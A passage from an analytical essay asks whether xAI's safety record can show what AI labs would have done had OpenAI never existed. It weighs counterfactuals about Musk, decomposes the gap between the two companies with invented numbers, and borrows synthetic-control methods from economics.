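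It is harder to say whether he would have founded a lab himself in the following years, because without OpenAI he would have had more reason to start one but less idea how to do it. From 2015 to 2018, OpenAI took up money and attention that he might have put into a lab of his own. But it also taught him what a lab needed. Sutskever's emails in 2017 persuaded him that progress depended on very large amounts of computing power, and he planned the Tesla lab around Karpathy, who had come from OpenAI. He started nothing in the 16 months after Google bought DeepMind, but that is the only period that shows what he did without OpenAI, and it is too short to settle much.

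An early Musk lab therefore seems possible but less likely than not. He seems more likely than not to have founded one later, after another company released a successful chatbot. He would have had most of the reasons he had in 2023, apart from his grievance against OpenAI, and he would have been more frightened if the chatbot had been Google's. Nobody knows when such a chatbot would have come out, so there is no good way to estimate when he would have founded the lab.

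### If OpenAI had stayed a small nonprofit

In this version, the founders give up on a for-profit in September 2017 and never change their minds. According to Zilis's notes from that month, Brockman and Sutskever believed a serious effort could raise hundreds of millions of dollars from donors, while Altman saw a definite path only to tens of millions. He thought $100 million might come through Holden Karnofsky, a leader of the effective altruism movement who disliked the for-profit plan.

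Musk's email of December 2018 shows that he would have thought even the highest of these sums too small. He would probably have kept hiring OpenAI's researchers for Tesla. A lab short of money and losing staff would have been in a weak position to refuse a merger, so he might eventually have got one.

He would also have had much less to be angry about. Musk told the jury that he was enthusiastic about his co-founders at first, then lost confidence in them, and in late 2022 came to feel that they were betraying their promise (PBS). Without Microsoft's billions, he would have had little reason to feel that they were betraying it.

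Musk probably would not have founded xAI in March 2023 if OpenAI had kept relying on donations. OpenAI could hardly have afforded to build ChatGPT that way, so he would have had neither its example to follow nor the same reason to feel insulted. We can mostly only guess what he would have done later. He might have started a competitor if Google had released a popular chatbot. He might also have returned to OpenAI with a large donation, since the founders would have kept the promise he cared about, and he had kept paying its rent for almost two years after saying it had no chance.

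### If Musk had won control of OpenAI

Brockman and Sutskever came close to accepting Musk's terms in 2017. That September, Musk's wealth manager sent him a table of shares, describing it as their proposal. It gave Musk 51.2% of the company and Altman, Brockman and Sutskever about 11% each. If they had signed, Musk would have had a general AI lab before the end of the year and no reason to found xAI. This is the most certain prediction, but only because it follows almost directly from the assumption.

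How long he would have kept control is less certain. Musk told the jury that his majority would have shrunk as it did at Tesla, where he started with a majority and now owns around 15%. At SpaceX, however, he expected to keep most of the votes even after selling shares to the public. He still runs both companies, so a smaller stake would not necessarily have meant less power.

A lab under Musk might never have made ChatGPT. In early 2018 he endorsed Karpathy's plan, under which OpenAI's researchers would have spent two or three years helping Tesla develop self-driving cars. Language research could have come second, and Musk showed little interest in it in December 2018. Some researchers would probably have left because they didn't want to work for a car company.

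On the other hand, Sutskever might have stayed, and he wanted bigger experiments above all. Musk believed the race needed billions of dollars a year, and by 2021 he could easily have raised that much. So his lab might have matched what OpenAI achieved, or done it sooner. It would probably have been less open than the nonprofit he later said he wanted, since one idea was to bury the work in Tesla. Any further prediction about this lab is little better than a guess.

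### Taking away OpenAI also changes Musk

In the bakery example, the second baker was the first one's former partner. Musk's case is even weaker evidence about a world without OpenAI, because he helped found OpenAI and learned much of what he knew about building AI there. Zilis, his closest adviser on AI, testified that she met him through Brockman and Altman. Without OpenAI, he would have had the same fortune and the same fear of Google, but different advisers and different ideas about what it takes to build AI.

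The answer also depends on why OpenAI doesn't exist. Suppose Page had convinced Musk in 2013 that AI was harmless, so Musk turned Altman down. OpenAI might never have started, and Musk would have had no reason to start another AI lab. Suppose instead that Musk had turned Altman down because he wanted a lab entirely his own. OpenAI might still never have started, but Musk would have founded something like xAI eight years earlier than he did.

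The sensible counterfactual changes as little as possible before May 2015 and assumes that Altman doesn't write to Musk that month. Musk is the same person up to that point, and only what happens to him afterwards changes. Google still buys DeepMind, as it should, because the purchase happened before OpenAI existed and so OpenAI can't have caused it.

By Musk's account, OpenAI was a reaction to Google, but Google then reacted to OpenAI, first in the competition for researchers and later in chatbots. Without OpenAI, Google might have had an even bigger lead, which would have alarmed Musk more. But it might also have been in less of a hurry to build AGI, which would have given him less to fear.

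## Can xAI's conduct show what would have happened without OpenAI?

xAI can show what an AI company is able to do and still stay in business. It is a much poorer guide to what would have happened without OpenAI. The gap between the two companies' safety records mixes OpenAI's effect with two errors: xAI may be unlike the lab that would have stood in OpenAI's place, and it behaves as it does partly because OpenAI exists. Musk probably would not have founded xAI when he did without OpenAI, so much of what xAI does belongs among OpenAI's effects.

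### The case for using xAI

The argument that xAI's conduct can show what would have happened without OpenAI starts from how much the two companies have in common. They sell similar products to the same customers, under the same laws, with the same kinds of chips and training methods. Musk helped found both, for some of the same reasons. xAI has also had plenty of money, so a lack of funds doesn't explain its weak safety record. If the market, the law and the technology are the same for both, they can't explain why xAI tests less and reports later, so the remaining explanation is how much weight each company gives to safety. On this view, xAI's record shows how a well-funded lab behaves when it gives safety little weight, and without OpenAI such a lab might have led the field.

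An advantage of this argument is that it relies on events that happened. Otherwise, anyone who asks what the world would be like without OpenAI has to imagine it, and people tend to imagine a world that suits their opinion of the company.

People who debate AI risk online make a general version of this argument. They compare companies that began with safety in mind to companies that didn't, and conclude that the field would have paid less attention to danger without the first kind. The comparison doesn't quite fit xAI, because Musk gave safety as a reason for founding it. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *When Guardrails Collapse* comes closer, treating the Grok scandals as evidence that global platforms "can rapidly degrade safety standards in pursuit of engagement and market share". But it uses Grok to ask whether Australia needs stricter rules, and doesn't assess OpenAI.

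Holden Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, told the interviewer Rob Wiblin in July 2025 that he would expect only a slight slowdown if everyone who thinks AI is very dangerous stayed away from AI companies, because the remaining companies would "snap up all the investment and capital and a lot of the talent". If he is right, a company less worried about AI's dangers would have taken OpenAI's place, and xAI might resemble that company.

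Karnofsky pointed out that he is married to Anthropic's president, so he has a stake in the idea that careful people should build AI. His thought experiment also begins in 2025, when several companies already knew how to build large language models. No company knew how in 2015, so it is much less clear that a competitor would have taken OpenAI's place straight away.

The case for using xAI to show what would have happened without OpenAI is weakest in its claim that the conditions were the same. xAI and OpenAI have faced roughly the same market and laws, but a lab that took OpenAI's place would have faced different ones, because OpenAI helped shape both. ChatGPT created much of the demand for chatbots, and lawmakers in California and Europe wrote most of their rules for the models behind them after ChatGPT had made those models famous.

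### What the gap between the companies contains

Four quantities make the error exact. They can measure any kind of conduct, as long as it is the same kind throughout.

- S is OpenAI's actual conduct.
- X is xAI's actual conduct.
- X0 is what xAI's conduct would have been if OpenAI had never existed.
- R0 is the conduct of the lab that would have stood in OpenAI's place.

Then:

S − X = (S − R0) + (R0 − X0) + (X0 − X)

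The equation is always true, because R0 and X0 cancel on the right. The first bracket is the effect we want to know, which is how OpenAI's conduct differs from that of its replacement. The second is the error from xAI being unlike that replacement. The third is the error from xAI's reaction to OpenAI.

Suppose the conduct in question is how many weeks a lab tests a model for dangers before releasing it. All the numbers in this table are invented.

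| Invented case | S | X | X0 | R0 | Gap (S − X) | True effect (S − R0) | Unlike the replacement (R0 − X0) | Reaction to OpenAI (X0 − X) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI made xAI less careful | 10 | 2 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| OpenAI made xAI more careful | 10 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 9 | 1 | −2 |
| The errors cancel | 10 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 8 | 8 | −1 | 1 |
| The replacement is more careful than OpenAI | 10 | 2 | 5 | 12 | 8 | −2 | 7 | 3 |

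In the first case, xAI would have tested for five weeks if it had not been trying to set itself apart from OpenAI, and OpenAI's replacement would have tested for six. The comparison attributes eight extra weeks of testing to OpenAI, twice the true number. In the second case, xAI would not have tested at all without OpenAI's example, and the comparison slightly understates OpenAI's effect. In the last case, OpenAI's existence made testing shorter, even though OpenAI tests for five times as long as xAI.

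An observer sees only S and X, which are the same in every row, so they can't identify the real row by measuring the gap more precisely. They would need evidence about X0 and R0, which means evidence about people's motives and who else might have built these systems.

There is good evidence that xAI is an unusual company. Axios' *AI arms race approaches IPO reckoning* (2026) described its path as the fastest and most unconventional in the AI race, relying on Musk's platforms, his politics and SpaceX's money. Fortune (2026) reported that all eleven of Musk's co-founders had left by May 2026. The article was about Reid Hoffman, an investor and former OpenAI director, who called xAI "a complete train wreck" at building models and said it was on its "third restart". Hoffman isn't neutral, but the departures are a matter of fact. A replacement for OpenAI would probably not have had a social network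 that published its chatbot's worst replies, and it might have kept its staff for longer.

This doesn't show whether OpenAI's replacement would have been more careful. Google or Microsoft would have had more customers to lose from a scandal, and would probably have stopped its chatbot from undressing people in photos. But it might never have tested whether the chatbot would help someone make biological weapons, because its managers might not have believed in that danger. Without OpenAI, language models could have arrived later and more quietly, as a dull product that cloud companies sold to other businesses. Their makers might have neglected safety because nobody raised the subject, which differs from building a chatbot to defy other companies' filters.

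xAI's reaction to OpenAI could also make the gap between the two companies' conduct either smaller or larger than OpenAI's true effect. In medical trials, contamination usually means that people in the control group get the treatment. *A framework for the design, conduct and interpretation of randomised controlled trials* explains that this dilutes the measured effect, because the two groups become more alike. If xAI had only copied OpenAI, the gap would likewise be smaller than OpenAI's true effect. But xAI also defines itself by being different from OpenAI, as if patients in the control group heard about the treatment and did the opposite, and that makes the gap too large. Since xAI has done both, there is no general rule for correcting the comparison.

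Timing also makes the comparison difficult. If powerful models would have arrived years later without OpenAI, its replacement might have had nothing dangerous to test in 2026. Comparing the labs when their models have similar abilities makes more sense, but by then the replacement would have had more years of other people's safety research to draw on, or less research overall if OpenAI's own work was important.

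### Can statistics remove the error?

Economists have the same problem when they study a policy that affects one region and spills over into its neighbors. The synthetic control method compares the region with a weighted average of other regions, with weights chosen so that the two match closely in the years before the policy. The difference between them afterward is the estimated effect. The method assumes that the policy didn't affect the other regions. If it did, they "no longer represent valid counterfactuals", as *Bayesian shrinkage priors for penalized synthetic control estimators* (2025) puts it.

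*Estimation and Inference for Synthetic Control Methods with Spillover Effects* (2019) warns that the obvious remedy, dropping the affected regions, can be impractical. Sometimes the policy has affected most or all of the regions, and the affected ones are often the best matches. Both problems apply to AI labs. The companies most like OpenAI are also the ones it influenced most.

Another remedy keeps the affected regions and works out how much they distort the result. Di Stefano and Mellace (2024), in *The inclusive synthetic control method*, apply it to the reunification of Germany, which affected incomes in West Germany and possibly in Austria, a natural country to compare it with. With invented numbers, it works like this:

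1. Suppose reunification cost West Germany 10 units of income per person and Austria 5.
2. Austria makes up 40% of West Germany's stand-in, and unaffected countries make up the rest. The stand-in therefore falls by 2, and West Germany seems to have lost only 8.
3. West Germany makes up 30% of Austria's stand-in, which falls by 3. Austria seems to have lost only 2.
4. The economist sees the 8 and the 2, and knows the weights. That gives two equations with two unknowns, and solving them recovers the true losses of 10 and 5.

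The weights come from data about the years before reunification. xAI has no data from before OpenAI, because Musk founded it more than seven years after OpenAI. Older companies such as Google existed before OpenAI, but in 2015 they weren't publishing chatbot safety tests that anyone could use for the comparison.

*Spillover Detection for Donor Selection in Synthetic Control Models* (2024) proposes a more modest method. It also uses earlier data to detect which comparison units the policy has affected, but it then puts bounds on how wrong the answer could be if the choice of units was mistaken. Anyone can do a rough version of this for xAI. In the invented example, the gap is eight weeks. If the replacement's testing would have been within two weeks of xAI's in a world without OpenAI, and OpenAI's existence lengthened xAI's testing by at most two weeks or shortened it by at most three, the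 true effect must be at least 8 − 2 − 3 = 3 weeks. It can't be more than 10, because testing can't last less than zero weeks.

That range would be useful because it would mean that OpenAI tested longer than its replacement would have. But it depends on the assumption that the replacement's testing time would have been within two weeks of xAI's, and nobody has evidence that precise.

### xAI as one of OpenAI's effects

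So far X0 has been an unknown number. If xAI would not have existed without OpenAI, X0 does not exist either. The second and third brackets are then undefined, but their sum, R0 − X, is still defined. That sum is the whole error in the comparison, and it cannot be divided into a part that comes from xAI being unusual and a part that comes from its reaction to OpenAI.

Musk's account supports treating xAI as an effect of OpenAI. In a July 2026 interview with The Economist, which CEOInterviews.AI transcribed as *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), he said he had created OpenAI as a counterweight to Google, and that Anthropic then came out of it. This had "knock-on effects that accelerated AI", which he had not intended. He concluded that he could "be sad about it or join the club".

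Musk said this three years after founding xAI, and it is a more flattering reason than resentment of Altman's success, the real motive according to a guess published in Fortune (2024). But he was also admitting that his own attempt to make AI safer had sped up its development, and people don't usually admit that sort of thing to make themselves look good. Both explanations make xAI a consequence of OpenAI, as does OpenAI's timeline of the dispute, which describes xAI as Musk's "OpenAI competitor".

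But in the same interview, Musk said that all roads seemed to lead to faster AI. If he believes that, he might have joined in after another company succeeded, and more likely than not would have once another lab released a popular chatbot. In that case, xAI exists in its present form because of OpenAI, but Musk might have run an AI lab anyway.

This changes which effects OpenAI's critics and defenders should count. In the first invented case, OpenAI tests for ten weeks, xAI tests for two, and OpenAI's replacement would have tested for six. If xAI would never have existed without OpenAI, and all other labs are ignored, the average is six weeks with or without OpenAI, since the replacement would have been the only lab. OpenAI is more careful than its replacement, but its existence leaves the average unchanged because it also led to a careless competitor.

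The result is worse if one accident at one lab is enough to cause a disaster. The risk then depends on the least careful lab, which tests for two weeks in the world with OpenAI and six in the world without it. Someone who used xAI as the baseline would get this backwards. They would credit the careful company for the difference between the two, even though the careless company was there because of the careful one.

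The example leaves out the possible benefits of a competitor, such as stopping another company from gaining too much power.

OpenAI can also be a cause of xAI's conduct without being to blame for it. Musk and his managers decided how much to test Grok, and OpenAI did not make them publish their reports late. But a comparison with a world without OpenAI has to count everything that would be missing from that world, whoever was at fault.

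xAI has also influenced OpenAI. If competition from xAI helped push OpenAI to restructure, as OpenAI says, then S already includes OpenAI's response to a company it helped bring about, and part of what looks like OpenAI's character is a reaction to xAI.

### Which features depend on OpenAI

Some of xAI's features depend on OpenAI much more than others, so people can use them selectively as evidence about a world without OpenAI, instead of treating xAI as a baseline or ignoring it. The ratings below are judgments, since nobody can measure the dependence.

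| Feature of xAI | Dependence on OpenAI | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Date of entry | Very strong | Makes 2023 look like the natural time for a new lab |
| Existence | Strong | Makes a world without OpenAI look more crowded |
| Type of product | Strong at first, weaker by 2026 | Makes chatbots look like the obvious first product |
| Speed | Fairly strong | Makes labs look more hurried than they would have been |
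| Politics | Moderate | Makes a rebellious chatbot look normal |
| Openness | Moderate at first, weak later | Makes early openness look like a principle |
| Safety reporting | Moderate, in both directions | Unclear |

xAI's founding date depends on OpenAI more than its existence does. Musk might have started a lab at several earlier points, but he did so only after ChatGPT came out. That timing also shaped xAI's products. In 2023, a new AI company that wanted customers made a chatbot, because OpenAI had just shown that millions of people would use one. By 2026, SpaceX was buying a coding tool and renting out computers, decisions that owed at least as much to Anthropic's success and the chip shortage as to OpenAI.

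xAI's speed has two sources. Musk has always pushed his companies to work fast, and xAI could borrow from his other businesses. But it was also trying to catch up, and distillation gave it a way to learn from OpenAI's models. Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026) describes the billions that Musk and Mark Zuckerberg spent as their answer to OpenAI and Anthropic pulling ahead. Zuckerberg's company, Meta, put $14.3 billion into the data company Scale AI after a disappointing model of its own. He didn't need a quarrel over a charity to do that, so xAI's hurry probably says more about being behind than about Musk's grudge.

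Grok's politics were a reaction to cautious chatbots, though these did not have to be OpenAI's. The Australian Institute of International Affairs argues that xAI relaxed its guardrails to make Grok feel "fun" and "edgy" and set it apart from competitors. If so, this is the clearest case of OpenAI and its imitators making xAI less careful, as in the first row of invented numbers. But Musk's opinions were his own, and a chatbot he made without any competitors might still have offended people.

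xAI's first open release is weak evidence of how open it would have been without OpenAI, because it came soon after Musk sued OpenAI, when he had a special reason to look open. His later retreat from openness is more informative, because he kept his best models closed even though he had strong reason to stay more open than OpenAI.

Safety reporting is the hardest to trace to a cause. Some of it comes from the law. In its December 2025 framework, xAI says the document complies with California's transparency law for frontier AI. In the June 2026 version, xAI credits the European Union's code of practice for its term for harmful manipulation and for the analysis behind its four main dangers. Some of the reporting also follows an industry pattern that OpenAI helped establish. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, finds that the policies of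 twelve companies, including xAI, have similar parts, such as thresholds for dangerous abilities and conditions for halting a release.

Fortune (2025) reported that Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at xAI's competitor Anthropic, called the release of Grok 4 without a safety report "reckless" and a break from the industry's best practices. Without OpenAI, those practices might not have existed, and xAI might have published even less. That would put safety reporting in the second row of invented numbers, where OpenAI made xAI more careful. But Musk's dislike of filters and his late start pushed xAI to be less careful, and we don't know which influence is stronger.

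xAI also stays out of the Frontier Model Forum, in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon share information about threats. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*, reports that Musk nevertheless wants competitors to go further: leading labs would hold regular calls about safety and give each other a week or two to examine new models before release. Musk said he would set aside his differences with Altman if they had to talk. He may have stayed out of the forum because OpenAI belongs to it, but there is no public evidence of that.

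### Doesn't every lab react to the others?

A defender of xAI as a baseline could object that no leading lab can meet this standard, because they all watch each other, hire each other's staff and copy each other's products. Gallagher argues in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that competition is weakening safety promises at Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI alike. On this view, excluding xAI because it reacted to OpenAI would mean excluding every other lab too, and we could never learn anything by comparing companies.

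The objection is correct that there is no clean comparator, but the size of the error depends on how strongly a company reacted to OpenAI, which varies a great deal. OpenAI may have changed how Google releases chatbots, but Google existed before OpenAI did. xAI might not have existed at all without OpenAI. The villagers in the bakery example would have learned more from a baker who had been in business for 20 years and only watched the newcomer's prices than from one who opened a shop to spite her.

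Comparing several companies also helps, because OpenAI did not influence them all in the same way. In July 2026, DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, and Mistral, a French one, failed the Future of Life Institute's safety index along with xAI, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Neither was founded by a former OpenAI chairman with a grievance, so Musk's quarrel with OpenAI is less necessary to explain xAI's grade.

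This still doesn't show what labs would have done without OpenAI. DeepSeek and Mistral also started in 2023, in the market ChatGPT had created. Meta, whose AI lab is older than OpenAI, came fourth. Perhaps late entrants neglect safety because they are trying to catch up, in which case OpenAI's early success contributed to that neglect. Or perhaps small companies publish less because they have fewer people to write reports. The index grades what companies disclose, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

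Comparing companies can reduce error caused by something specific to one of them, such as Musk's resentment, but it can't remove an influence they all share.

### Is xAI better for judging Anthropic?

xAI has one clear advantage as a comparator for Anthropic. To judge Anthropic, we have to imagine a world without Anthropic but with OpenAI still in it. OpenAI's influence on xAI then does no harm to the comparison, because it is present in both worlds. Only Anthropic's influence on xAI counts as contamination.

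For xAI's first three years, that influence seems to have been small. Musk had not founded Anthropic or been pushed out of it, and when he announced his plans in 2023 he complained about OpenAI, Microsoft and Google. ChatGPT and Microsoft's billions would probably have been enough to bring investors in, though Anthropic may have heated up the race and so helped xAI raise money sooner.

The advantage shrank in May 2026, when Musk leased Anthropic a supercomputer (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic agreed to pay about $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, though either side can end the deal with 90 days' notice (eWeek's *Elon Musk Says He Was Wrong About Anthropic, Calls It AI Leader*). That comes to about $15 billion a year, more than four times xAI's 2025 revenue. SpaceX now has a strong reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic, and xAI has been measuring its models against Anthropic's. xAI's conduct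 up to early 2026 is therefore better evidence than its conduct since.

If nobody had founded Anthropic, a company like xAI probably would not have taken its place. Anthropic's founders might have stayed at OpenAI and made it more careful, or left for Google or universities. A startup that Musk controls is a poor match for any of these outcomes. The reaction term in the equation is smaller for Anthropic than for OpenAI, but the other error, the difference between xAI and the replacement, may be just as large.

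xAI's late reports and thin testing in 2025 are better evidence of what a competitor did without Anthropic's commitments than of what would have happened without OpenAI. They don't show how much Anthropic has improved the world.

### What xAI's record can still prove

One example is enough to prove that a practice is possible, whatever the reasons behind it. xAI's conduct can therefore support some conclusions even if we don't know what would have happened without OpenAI. xAI, a leading AI company, sold Grok 4 for six weeks without a safety report, and investors kept funding it. This is evidence against the claim that the market alone forces careful reporting.

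The proof applies only to a company with unusual advantages. Musk could support xAI through a scandal with money from his other businesses, whereas a startup without a rich owner might have collapsed. The proof is also limited to the present market, where investors have been eager to fund AI partly because of ChatGPT. In a market with less money and attention, customers might have been more demanding, or they might not have known what to ask for.

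The law placed some limits on xAI that its investors didn't. xAI restricted Grok's sexualized images only after a public outcry and after the first foreign governments had blocked Grok. Its record is therefore stronger evidence that governments can change a lab's behavior than that a lab will do whatever it likes.

xAI also shows that OpenAI had some choice. If a competitor could sell advanced models with fewer outside tests and later reports, then neither the technology nor the customers forced OpenAI to do more. This doesn't establish why it did more. Its staff may have cared about safety, or it may have had more users, more lawsuits and more to lose. A replacement of the same size might have made the same choice for the same commercial reasons, and then OpenAI's extra testing would be no gain over the alternative.

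A founder's fear of AI is not enough to make a lab careful. Musk had both that fear and a plan for making AI safe when he founded xAI. People should therefore be cautious about predicting a lab's conduct from its founder's speeches, whether the lab is xAI, OpenAI or a hypothetical lab in place of either.

The similarities between the two companies may be the most useful evidence. xAI's opposition to OpenAI gives it a reason to be different, which can easily exaggerate their differences. That opposition can't explain why xAI became a for-profit company without a binding public purpose, or why it keeps its best models closed, since Musk had attacked OpenAI for much the same things. The more likely explanation is that building these models costs billions of dollars and investors want something to own. Musk could instead have copied OpenAI because its methods worked, but doing so embarrassed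 him in court. The same financial pressure would have existed without OpenAI, though perhaps not as soon.
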